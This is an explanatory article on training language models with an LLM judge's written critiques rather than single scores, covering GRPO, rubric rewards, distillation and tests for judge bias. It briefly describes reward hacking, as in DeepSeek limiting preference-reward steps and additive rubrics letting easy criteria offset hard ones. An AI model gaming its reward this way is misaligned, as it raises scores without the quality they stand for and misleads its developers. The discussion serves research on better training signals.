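# Training language models on a judge's written critiques instead of its scores

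## Judges, scores and critiques in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a large language model after its initial training on text. The model writes an answer, a program or another model gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, each answer it samples a *rollout*, and the score the *scalar reward*.

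For some tasks, such as writing a story or summarising an article, no simple program can work out the score. Developers usually use a *judge* for these, a second language model that reads and assesses each rollout. A judge can write a full *critique* covering the text's strengths, faults and possible fixes, but standard training keeps only the score. Several research groups have tried to use the critique as well.

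### Tasks with and without an answer key

A few lines of code can check a reply to "What is 348 + 276?" and return 1 if the answer is 624 and 0 if it isn't. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on checkable tasks alone. The model had to put its final answer to each math problem in a box so that a rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared tests. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

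An article has no single correct summary, and two good ones may share almost no phrases. Two mediocre summaries may also have different faults, with one accurate but clumsy and the other well written but missing the main point. Researchers long relied on ROUGE, a metric that measures how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) described ROUGE as a rough proxy for quality. Other researchers had already criticised it for correlating poorly with human judgements.

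DeepSeek faced the same divide with its next model, DeepSeek-R1, which also had to write and converse. It kept fixed rules for mathematics and code, and for general requests it used *reward models*, which are trained to predict which outputs people or other models prefer. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own earlier model had compared. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward in ways that do not improve, or even harm, the quality the reward stands for.

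### One training step

Much of the research on judges and critiques starts from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For a single prompt, one GRPO step works as follows.

1. The training program draws a prompt from its collection, say "Summarise this article in two sentences".
2. The policy samples a group of rollouts for that prompt. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
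3. The judge reads every rollout and gives it a score, which becomes its scalar reward.
4. The program converts each reward into an *advantage*, a measure of how far the rollout lies above or below the rest of its group.
5. The program changes the policy's internal weights. Rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less so.

DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*. A training step also covers many prompts. In *LLM-as-a-Coach*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) used batches of 256 prompts with 8 rollouts each, which makes 2,048 texts per batch for the judge to read.

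The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's mean reward $\bar r$, divided by the standard deviation $s_r$ of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Suppose a judge gives four summaries 8, 7, 5 and 4 out of 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.58, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. A score of 7 gets a positive advantage here, but it would get a negative one in a group with a mean of 8.

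Every token of a rollout (a token is a word or a piece of one) then receives the same advantage. If a summary with one excellent sentence and one false one scores above its group's mean, the update makes both sentences more likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer variant for mathematics, in which a model scores each reasoning step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. This requires a text that divides into steps and a model that can score each step. Judges of stories and summaries normally score the whole text.

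Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. Scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7 have a standard deviation of only 0.43, so the summary with the 8 gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the clear winner in the earlier group. If the judge is noisy, that extra point may be due to chance.

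GRPO limits changes to the policy in two ways. It compares each token's new probability with its probability under the version of the policy that generated the rollout, and it gives no further credit once the ratio passes a set limit. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. Stiennon and colleagues had already used such a penalty, partly to keep the policy from producing summaries unlike any that their reward model had seen. Their algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

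### How the score developed, 2020 to 2025

Early work took its rewards from a model trained on people's judgements. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 64,832 comparisons in which hired labellers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They then built a reward model by adding an output layer that produces a single number to a model that could already summarise. For a preferred summary with reward $r_1$ and a rejected one with reward $r_0$, the training loss was $-\log \sigma(r_1 - r_0)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as $r_1$ increases relative to $r_0$. They then used reinforcement learning to train a summarising model to score higher on the reward model, which gave one reward per summary, after the last token.

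Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the gain came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference by about 5%, though labellers still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Labellers agreed with the researchers on which summary was better in 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another in 73%, so even a perfect imitation of one person's preferences would often conflict with another's.

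Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of these comparisons with a language model's judgments. They wrote down roughly ten principles, asked a model which of two responses better satisfied one of them, and trained a reward model on the answers. Humans still provided the labels for helpfulness, but the model alone provided those for harmlessness. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In an earlier stage of the same procedure, the model criticised its own responses in writing and then revised them, and the team trained on the revisions. Written critiques therefore entered training at almost the same time as AI-made scores.

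A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested whether a general-purpose model could judge without special training. The judge either compared two answers, graded one answer on its own, or graded it against a reference solution. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but the study also found biases, such as favoring long answers. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly, and a group of 16 rollouts contains 120 pairs. Grading each answer separately takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the grades may shift when the judge model changes. A reward model of the 2020 type outputs only a number, while a judge also explains its verdict, which Zheng and colleagues counted as an advantage because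 people can read the explanation.

The latest step in this history is the *rubric*, a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a judge checks an output. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where examiners use rubrics to mark essays. They distinguish three kinds of scoring: a single overall mark, scores on several dimensions (such as accuracy and style), and the most finely divided kind, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this last kind for training. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and in one version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the rollout meets. They point out that the checkable task is then a special case. For 348 + 276, the rubric has one criterion, which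 is whether the answer is 624.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) call judges with rubrics "indispensable" for tasks that no program can check, but warn that rubrics add design choices of their own and do not remove the judges' failures. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes the usual system as a generator that writes criteria for the request and a judge that applies them.

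### The same summary with a score and with a critique

In an invented news item, a town council voted 6 to 3 to close the Mill Street library in March. Visits had fallen by a third, and the roof needed repairs costing £400,000. Two councillors asked for a six-month delay so that residents could raise the money, but were outvoted. A policy summarises the item: "The council will close the Mill Street library because too few people use it. Many residents are angry about the decision." A judge could respond to this summary with a score or a written critique.

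| Score | Critique |
|---|---|
| 7/10 | The first sentence puts the decision up front and is easy to follow. It gives low use as the only reason and leaves out the £400,000 roof repair. Nothing in the article supports the second sentence: there is no mention of anger. The closing date is missing. Cut the second sentence and use the space for the roof and the date. |

GRPO would subtract the group mean from the score of 7 and apply the result equally to the sound opening and the made-up anger. The critique distinguishes the two and includes a fix. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places such text between two older training signals. A scalar reward carries very little information about what went wrong. A demonstration, a complete good answer for the model to copy, carries a great deal, but a person or a stronger model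 has to write it. A critique is easier to obtain than a demonstration and can still locate an error or suggest a fix.

### Learning from a teacher

The formula for the advantage takes numbers, so it can't use a written critique directly. Developers can get around this with *distillation*, which trains one model, the student, to match the outputs or word probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher's probabilities give the student a training signal for each token, whereas GRPO applies one number to the whole text. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the student, or an earlier copy of it, with extra text such as a critique in its prompt.

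Training of this kind needs a measure of how far apart the two models are. A common choice is the *reverse KL divergence* (KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, the two statisticians who introduced it). At a given point in the text, let $p(v)$ be the student's probability for the next token $v$ and $q(v)$ the teacher's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the library summary so far reads "The council will close the branch in", and the student gives "spring" and "March" a probability of 0.5 each. A teacher that has read the critique, which asks for the date, gives "spring" 0.1 and "March" 0.9. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.51. "Spring" contributes +0.80 and "March" −0.29, so the student is penalised for giving "spring" a higher probability than the teacher does.

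"Reverse" means that each term is weighted by the student's probability, so the measure depends mostly on what the student would write and is barely affected by good continuations the student would never produce. The opposite version weights by the teacher's probabilities. In practice, the student writes a rollout, and the program compares the two models on it token by token. The penalty for drift in GRPO has the same form, with the reference model in place of the teacher.

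### Four routes from critique to training

Researchers have put critiques into training in four ways, and the borders between them are loose.

- They can improve the score. The judge works through a critique or a rubric before it settles on a number, and the policy still trains on the number alone.
- They can revise and imitate. A model rewrites the rollout in the light of the critique, and the policy trains on the rewritten text as an example to copy, as in the first stage of the procedure of Bai and colleagues.
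- They can add the critique to the reinforcement learning loop. Song and colleagues let the policy try again after reading the critique and train it to produce the better second attempt at the first try. In another method they train it to predict the critique. They call the first of these self-distillation, although it still depends on a scalar reward.
- They can distil. Ye and colleagues have the feedback model turn its assessment into general advice, put that advice in front of a teacher, and train the policy towards the teacher's word probabilities with the reverse KL divergence, without any score.

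## What is lost when a critique becomes one number

Turning a critique into a GRPO update loses information in four steps. The training program discards the judge's text, adds up the verdicts on separate criteria, subtracts the group's mean total, and applies the result to every token of the rollout. The following invented example shows each step with numbers.

### Four summaries of one article

A judge checks summaries against four yes-or-no criteria. A summary earns 4 points for being faithful to the article, 3 for containing the main point, 2 for being concise and 1 for being readable. The policy writes four summaries, whose scores have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

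| Summary | Faithful (4) | Main point (3) | Concise (2) | Readable (1) | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 7 | 0 |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes | 7 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | 5 | −1.41 |
| D | yes | yes | yes | no | 9 | +1.41 |

A score leaves out the text of the critique. The judge may have written that C's last sentence mentions a protest that isn't in the article, but a score of 5 doesn't identify the sentence or the error. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* compares this to a cake judge who likes the ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker will have to bake many more cakes to find out about the cherries. Scoring each stage of the work separately would show where the problem is, but not what it is or how to fix it.

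Four yes-or-no criteria allow 16 patterns of passes and failures, but adding them up with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 produces only 11 totals. A and B have the same total. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that a rubric provides its full range of reward levels only when no two patterns have the same weighted sum, and that the optimiser receives only the sum. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give every pattern its own total, but the policy still wouldn't be told which pattern a total stands for. Adding also lets passes on easy criteria make up for failures on hard ones, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) links to reward hacking. B, for example, leaves out the main point but makes up the three points by being short and readable.

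Subtracting the mean leaves A and B with an advantage of zero. Their scores help set the mean for C and D, but neither text changes the policy except through the penalty for drift. A is long and clumsy and B omits the news, but the update corrects neither fault. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a reward design in which a group's rewards are not all equal when its rollouts differ in quality. These four scores meet that requirement even though A and B tie.

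If all four summaries had scored 7, every advantage would be zero and the group would give no reward-based update at all, whatever the critiques contained. Song and colleagues worked out how often this happens with pass-or-fail rewards, in their case for second attempts written after a critique. If each of $N$ rollouts passes with probability $p$, the whole group gets the same reward with probability

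$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

When training compares pass/fail scores within a group of responses, a group whose scores are all the same gives no signal. If each response passes independently with probability $p$, this happens to a group of 8 less than 1% of the time when $p$ is 0.5, 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99, so the signal fades as the policy gets good at the task.

**Spreading the result over the tokens.** All of C's tokens receive the same advantage, −1.41, so its opening sentence, which gives the main point briefly, becomes less likely along with the invented protest. Better ways of combining criteria don't change this. *Focal Reward* (2026) introduces one, but still uses a single advantage for all of a rollout's tokens.

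### How often judges give equal scores

Ties like the one between A and B are common with real judges, not just in examples with conveniently chosen weights. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 of the available values, and 66.5% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference labels.

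In the same study, the judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts, since some prompts drew better responses overall. GRPO removes that variation when it subtracts the mean, and trains on the differences within each prompt, where this judge was weaker. Landesberg ran no training, and the four responses to each prompt came partly from different models. In a pilot with responses from a single model, which is closer to a GRPO group, picking the response the judge scored highest of four captured 2.2% of the possible gain over a random pick, compared with 21.0% in the main study. The pilot had only 24 prompts.

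Asking the judge to compare responses directly breaks most ties. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg found that direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the scores tied but the reference labels did not, the comparison agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time, so the judge could often detect a difference that its scores didn't show. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar drop in ties with descriptions from a landing simulation. The stronger of its two judges gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs tied on score, but only 2.7% tied when the judge ranked them.

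Comparing responses can also fail. When Landesberg fixed the computing budget and had the judge compare every pair among four responses, comparison did worse than scoring. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train research agents, first scored reports criterion by criterion, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum. Its developers then compared each report with one by a stronger model, but the policy lost nearly every comparison, so the scores tied at the bottom of the scale instead. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) bases its rewards on tournaments among the policy's own outputs in each group, rather than on comparisons with a better writer. A forced ranking can still assign different ranks to texts of equal quality, and the policy doesn't learn from any of these comparisons that A is wordy or that B lacks the news.

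### Normalising each criterion separately

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trace part of the loss to adding the rewards together before normalizing them. For example, one group of two rollouts scored on two pass-or-fail rewards might have totals of 0 and 1, and another might have 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages because it divides by the standard deviation of the totals, even though passing both tests should count for more than passing one.

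Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises first and adds afterwards. For rollout $i$, with reward $r_{ik}$ and weight $w_k$ for criterion $k$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}$$

where the mean and standard deviation come from that criterion's rewards within the group. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch. Before that step, the group with totals of 0 and 2 gets advantages twice as large as the group with 0 and 1.

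For the four summaries, this formula gives 0, 0, −4.62 and +4.62, so A and B still tie. Every criterion splits the group three to one, so all four standard deviations are equal and normalising each criterion separately only multiplies the old result by a constant. If a fifth summary passes everything, the standard deviations differ, and GDPO gives A −1.32 and B −1.78, where GRPO would give both −0.34. Whether GDPO gives two texts different values therefore depends on what else is in the group. Three rollouts that each pass exactly one of two equally weighted tests also all get zero, because the two normalised rewards cancel, although Liu and colleagues say GDPO would separate such a group.

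In their experiments, GDPO did better than GRPO at tool use, mathematics and programming, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME problems. Programs can check those rewards, so the results don't show how well GDPO would work with a judge's verdicts on prose. Liu and colleagues also found that a policy tends to maximize the easiest reward whatever its weight, so they gave the easy reward only once a harder one passed a threshold. If the rubric similarly counted concision and readability only for summaries that are faithful and contain the main point, the scores would become 7, 4, 3 and 9, and the advantages +0.52, −0.73, −1.15 and +1.36. A would now score higher than B, which is the order most editors would choose.

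Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train on one class of criteria at a time, such as accuracy or completeness, instead of on a total score. They prove that if the classes' scores have equal variance and aren't perfectly correlated, the weighted average of those scores varies less than the score for any single class. Over groups of 16 responses, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the total and 0.16 to 0.20 for the individual classes. On health questions with rubrics written by experts, their method scored 0.011 to 0.026 higher than training on the total, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof doesn't fully explain this gain. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a uniformly smaller spread leaves the advantages unchanged. The smaller spread would matter only if the judge's noise shrank less than the real differences between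 responses did.

### The bandwidth argument

Ye and colleagues put the loss in bits. A score from 1 to 10 can take ten values, so it carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. Some reward models output a number in bf16, a 16-bit format, which caps the reward at 16 bits. A text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry up to

$$1{,}024 \times \log_2 150{,}000 \approx 17{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

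That is more than 5,000 times the capacity of the 1–10 score and more than 1,000 times that of the bf16 value.

These figures are upper limits on capacity. Ye and colleagues caution that they don't measure usable supervision, since language is redundant and a model may extract the advice badly. A random string of tokens would come closest to the 17,600 bits but teach the model nothing. Scores also fall short of their limits. The 20 or so values in Landesberg's study carry at most 4.3 bits, while a scale of 0 to 100 used in full would carry 6.7.

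The ratio also compares a single critique with a single score, while training uses many. The scores for the 2,048 rollouts in one of Ye and colleagues' batches can carry up to about 6,800 bits. Capacity also had little relation to test scores in one of their training comparisons. Training with a teacher that read the full critique led to a score of 67.9, compared with 68.1 for a teacher that read only the rubric and 67.7 for ordinary scalar rewards.

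### A toy experiment with five reward levels

Ye and colleagues also built a small simulation to show what rounding does to a preference. The policy is a probability distribution over 200 tokens, and each "answer" is one token. The judge has an ideal distribution $p^*$ in mind. In one condition, the policy samples a token $y$ and receives a reward rounded to one of $L$ levels:

$$r(y) = \left\lfloor \frac{p^*(y)}{\max_{y'} p^*(y')}\,(L-1) + 0.5 \right\rfloor$$

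In one condition, a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the expected reward, with a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution. In the other, which stands in for learning from text, the policy is trained directly to minimise its reverse KL divergence from $p^*$.

When the target divides tokens into right and wrong, two reward levels are enough, and both conditions end up close to $p^*$. A later experiment used a smooth target with two peaks and five reward levels. Direct matching recovered the curve, but reinforcement learning produced a staircase. The rounding rule gives a token with 88% of the peak probability the same top reward as the peak, and the policy learned to make such tokens equally likely.

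The staircase follows from the objective. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy gives each token a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so five possible rewards allow at most five distinct probabilities. With an unrounded reward of $\beta \log p^*(y)$, the same formula gives the smooth target exactly, so using a scalar reward doesn't by itself cause the staircase.

The comparison also favours direct matching because that condition receives the whole of $p^*$, as though a critique could specify the ideal distribution perfectly. The paper presents the simulation as a source of intuition, not as a faithful model of the full training method or a proof of a limit on all scalar rewards. The simulation does illustrate a real difficulty with stories and summaries, where many good texts can share the top score.

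### How many attempts a learner needs

When success is rare, learning from a scalar reward takes many rollouts. Song and colleagues analyse a policy that gets a reward of 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Failures contribute nothing to the estimated update, so its average size is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the noise between rollouts is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Averaging over $n$ rollouts improves it by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a reliable estimate of even one component of the update takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ rollouts. At a success rate of 1%, that is about a hundred rollouts, and 92% of groups of 8 would contain no success.

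They add that even the successful rollouts may reveal only a few of the directions in which the model needs to change. Their analysis assumes a simplified policy and a fixed set of rollouts, as at the start of training. It also applies better to puzzles than to prose, since even a poor summary usually earns some points and the policy can learn from partial credit.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) give a more general theory in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. Their learner tries an action and receives text about it, but never sees the reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses about the task and eliminates those that the text contradicts. They measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of actions in which each new action's reward could still be uncertain, given the feedback on the earlier ones.

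One of their examples is a hidden solution with $L$ steps, each drawn from a set $S$ of possible steps. The last column applies their formulas to 5 steps with 10 options each, leaving out constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty, up to a constant | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert \times L$ | 50 |
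| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The complete solution | constant | 1 |

Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from text is never harder than learning from reward by this measure, provided the text distinguishes between any two hypotheses that predict different rewards.

The largest drop in the table, from 100,000 to 50, doesn't require language, because the position of the first wrong step is a number. A reward that counted the correct steps before it would carry the same information, so a better scalar can close much of the gap. But a count of correct steps can't produce the further drop from 50 to 5, which depends on a correction that gives the right step.

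The theory covers only a learner that reads its feedback in context, so it doesn't guarantee anything about updates to a model's weights. The feedback may be noisy but must be unbiased, meaning that on average the true hypothesis fits it at least as well as any other. If the feedback is random text, the difficulty of learning is infinite.

Stanford AI Lab's experiments on drug design give the claim about efficiency some practical support. A language model that revised candidate molecules after reading detailed feedback needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than a reinforcement learning method. That system also left the model's weights unchanged, and the feedback included computed chemical properties, which are more dependable than a judge's opinion of a story.

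### What many scores can recover

The case against scalar rewards is strongest for a single score, because several scores together can provide information that one score doesn't. Anyone who knew which criteria each of the four summaries met could work out every weight in the rubric from their total scores. D and A differ only in concision, so their scores of 9 and 7 put its weight at 2. C passes on the main point and concision and scores 5, which leaves 3 for the main point. A's 7 then gives 4 for faithfulness, and B's 7 gives 1 for readability.

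The policy doesn't have those labels, but GRPO does something similar statistically. *CompoWorld* (2026) splits the advantage into one term per criterion. Let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if rollout $i$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_j$ be the share of the group that meets it. The advantage is then proportional to

$$\sum_j w_j \,(b_{ij} - p_j)$$

For A, the terms are +1 for faithfulness, +0.75 for the main point, −1.5 for concision and −0.25 for readability, which happen to cancel to zero. In other rollouts they won't, and the update over a group is a weighted sum of one update per criterion. (The derivation applies to the first update from a set of rollouts, before GRPO's limit on changes in probability takes effect.) Ties like the one between A and B slow learning but needn't prevent it. The policy does need rollouts in which the criteria vary independently. If every faithful summary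 it wrote were also long, it couldn't learn from any number of scores that the judge rewards faithfulness and penalizes length.

Averaging can also undo the rounding of scores. If a judge gives a text 8 in six readings and 7 in four, the average is 7.6, a value its scale doesn't contain. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) averages eight readings per response for this reason. Weighting each possible score by the judge's probability for it gives a similar average without repeated sampling. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that such averages picked up slight preferences, while the single most likely score often produced ties. *TrustJudge* (2025) also uses these probabilities to produce nearly continuous scores, which rarely tie. Averaging removes noise but not bias, so if a judge overrates long summaries, its average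 scores for them will also be too high.

Scores are weakest when the policy never produces the better text. If none of the sampled summaries of the library article mentions the £400,000 roof repair, scoring them can't reward its inclusion, but a critique can supply the missing fact in one sentence.

A critique can just as easily supply a false fact. If the judge misreads the article and asks the policy to correct the closing date to April, the policy is given a specific error to learn, and the mistaken critique takes up as much of the 17,600-bit channel as an accurate one. A score that is one point too low shifts the advantages in its group only a little, and random errors of that kind average out over many rollouts.

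## Testing the judge for bias before training

Averaging doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors, such as an extra point for every long summary. Developers can look for these errors before training by running the judge on a fixed set of texts. They might take 200 prompts with four outputs each from the policy they plan to train and ask people to compare some of the outputs. They might then change one thing at a time, such as the order, length or formatting of the texts. They should also rerun the judge with nothing changed to see how much its verdicts vary on their own.

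Under GRPO, a policy learns from a judge's bias only if the bias favours some rollouts in a group over others. If a judge adds a point to every AI-written text, all of the policy's rollouts get the point, and subtracting the group mean removes it. By 2023, Zheng and colleagues had described several biases that do favour some rollouts over others, and more recent measurements show that the size of these biases differs widely between judges.

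### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts reads both in the same prompt, and its verdict can depend on which comes first. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) defines a *position flip* as a change in the judge's preference when the two texts are swapped. One of the two verdicts on such a pair must disagree with the human label, so the judge's accuracy across both orders is no better than chance.

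To test for this, developers run every pair in both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a formula that separates a preference for a text from a preference for a position. The judge chooses one of five verdicts, from "A much better" (+2) through a tie (0) to "B much better" (−2), where A is whichever text comes first. With $v_{\text{fwd}}$ for the verdict in the original order and $v_{\text{rev}}$ for the verdict after the swap,

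$$q = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} - v_{\text{rev}}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_{\text{fwd}} + v_{\text{rev}}}{2}$$

Here $q$ is the preference for the text that originally came first, and $b$ is the preference for the first position. Suppose a judge finds the library summary slightly better than a rival when the library summary comes first (+1), and the rival much better when the rival comes first (+2). Then $q$ is −0.5 and $b$ is 1.5. The judge slightly prefers the rival, but its preference for the first position is three times as strong. The formula assumes equal steps between the verdicts and can mislead at the ends of the scale, where the judge has no stronger verdict to give.

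*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured position bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. It defined the bias as how far the first position's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest bias, at 0.002, and Qwen 3 8B had the largest, at 0.192. If there are no ties, a bias of 0.192 means that the judge changed its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. Models that reason before they answer generally had less bias, but of the three newer ones that the paper predicted would stay below 0.05, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

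A bias near zero doesn't rule out flips, because flips towards the first and second positions cancel in this measure. *BayesJudge* (2026) counts them separately for three judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries.

| Judge | Chose the first text in both orders | Chose the second text in both orders | Other inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
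| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |

GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary here, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) the same model favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's position bias on their own task instead of relying on a published figure.

The usual correction for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts disagree, as the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. This doubles the number of judgments, and a tie gives the policy nothing to learn from. Ties may be common in GRPO because rollouts from one policy are often close in quality, which is when position bias is strongest, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Will the Judge Flip?* trains a simple classifier to predict flips from the judge's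 internal activations just before its first verdict, which could avoid many of the second runs.

Scoring one text at a time avoids bias from the order of the texts, but the order of the rubric can still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compares rankings of the same responses under a fixed rubric order and under balanced orders. Even with the least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset. Randomly shuffling the rubric is an easy remedy, but it turns a consistent error into noise unless developers also average several runs.

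### Length

A longer text has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had models write sections of scientific papers without a length limit. The models' sections were up to three times as long as the ones people had written, and the extra length tended to raise their rubric scores.

*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. This is easy to calculate, but a longer summary may really be better, so a positive correlation isn't proof of bias. A regression can take people's preferences into account:

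$$\log \frac{P(\text{judge picks A})}{P(\text{judge picks B})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 h + \beta_2 (\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $h$ is +1 if people preferred text A and −1 if they preferred B, and $\ell$ is a text's length. If $\beta_2$ is above zero, the judge favours longer texts more than people's preferences can explain. If developers place the texts in random order, $\beta_0$ also reflects any preference the judge has for the first position.

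People can favour long texts too, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers seem to have done, and the regression then counts part of the bias as quality. A padding test avoids this problem because it doesn't need human labels. Developers take the library summary, add a sentence that repeats the closure in other words, and ask the judge to compare the two versions. The extra sentence adds no information, so a judge that repeatedly prefers the padded version has a length bias.

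*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length or cutting all texts to a fixed length before judging. Cutting a story can remove its ending, so setting a length in the prompt is safer. Li and colleagues did this in their main experiments, asking for a section within about 15% of the original's length. Their models could meet this limit, but used much of their reasoning to count words.

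### Agreement with readers of stories

Developers also need readers' preferences to test whether a judge can recognise a good story, because an audit for bias doesn't show this. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes these preferences from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a story and others vote for the stories they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing judges, which have to pick the story with more votes in each pair.

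Fein and colleagues used only stories with at least 10 votes and dropped pairs with nearly equal counts. Because older stories have had more time to collect votes, they used only pairs in which the newer story won. At first, 65% of the winners were longer than the losers, so a judge could have agreed with the votes about 65% of the time by always choosing the longer story. The team removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced, which lowered that strategy's agreement with the votes to about 50%.

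| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, off the shelf | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, off the shelf | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off the shelf | 73% |
| Trained reward model that outputs a number | 78% |
| Trained judge that names the better story | 78% |
| Trained judge that writes its reasons first | 72% |

The off-the-shelf judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Training mattered more than size here, since the best reward model had only 8 billion parameters. Writing out reasons made the trained judge worse. It learned to reason from explanations by GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes only 70% of the time as a judge, so the trained judge may have picked up some of GPT-4.1's errors. In a separate test, a small reward model trained without length balancing levelled off at 70% and usually preferred the longer story.

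Reddit votes measure a story's popularity with the forum's readers. Fein and colleagues point out that humour, posting time and the author's reputation also affect the count. Readers voted on each story separately, so someone who liked one story in a pair may never have seen the other. The votes still carry some information about the writing. A simple model that used only a few recognisable features, such as characters' inner thoughts or long passages of world-building, predicted the winner 61% of the time. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke.

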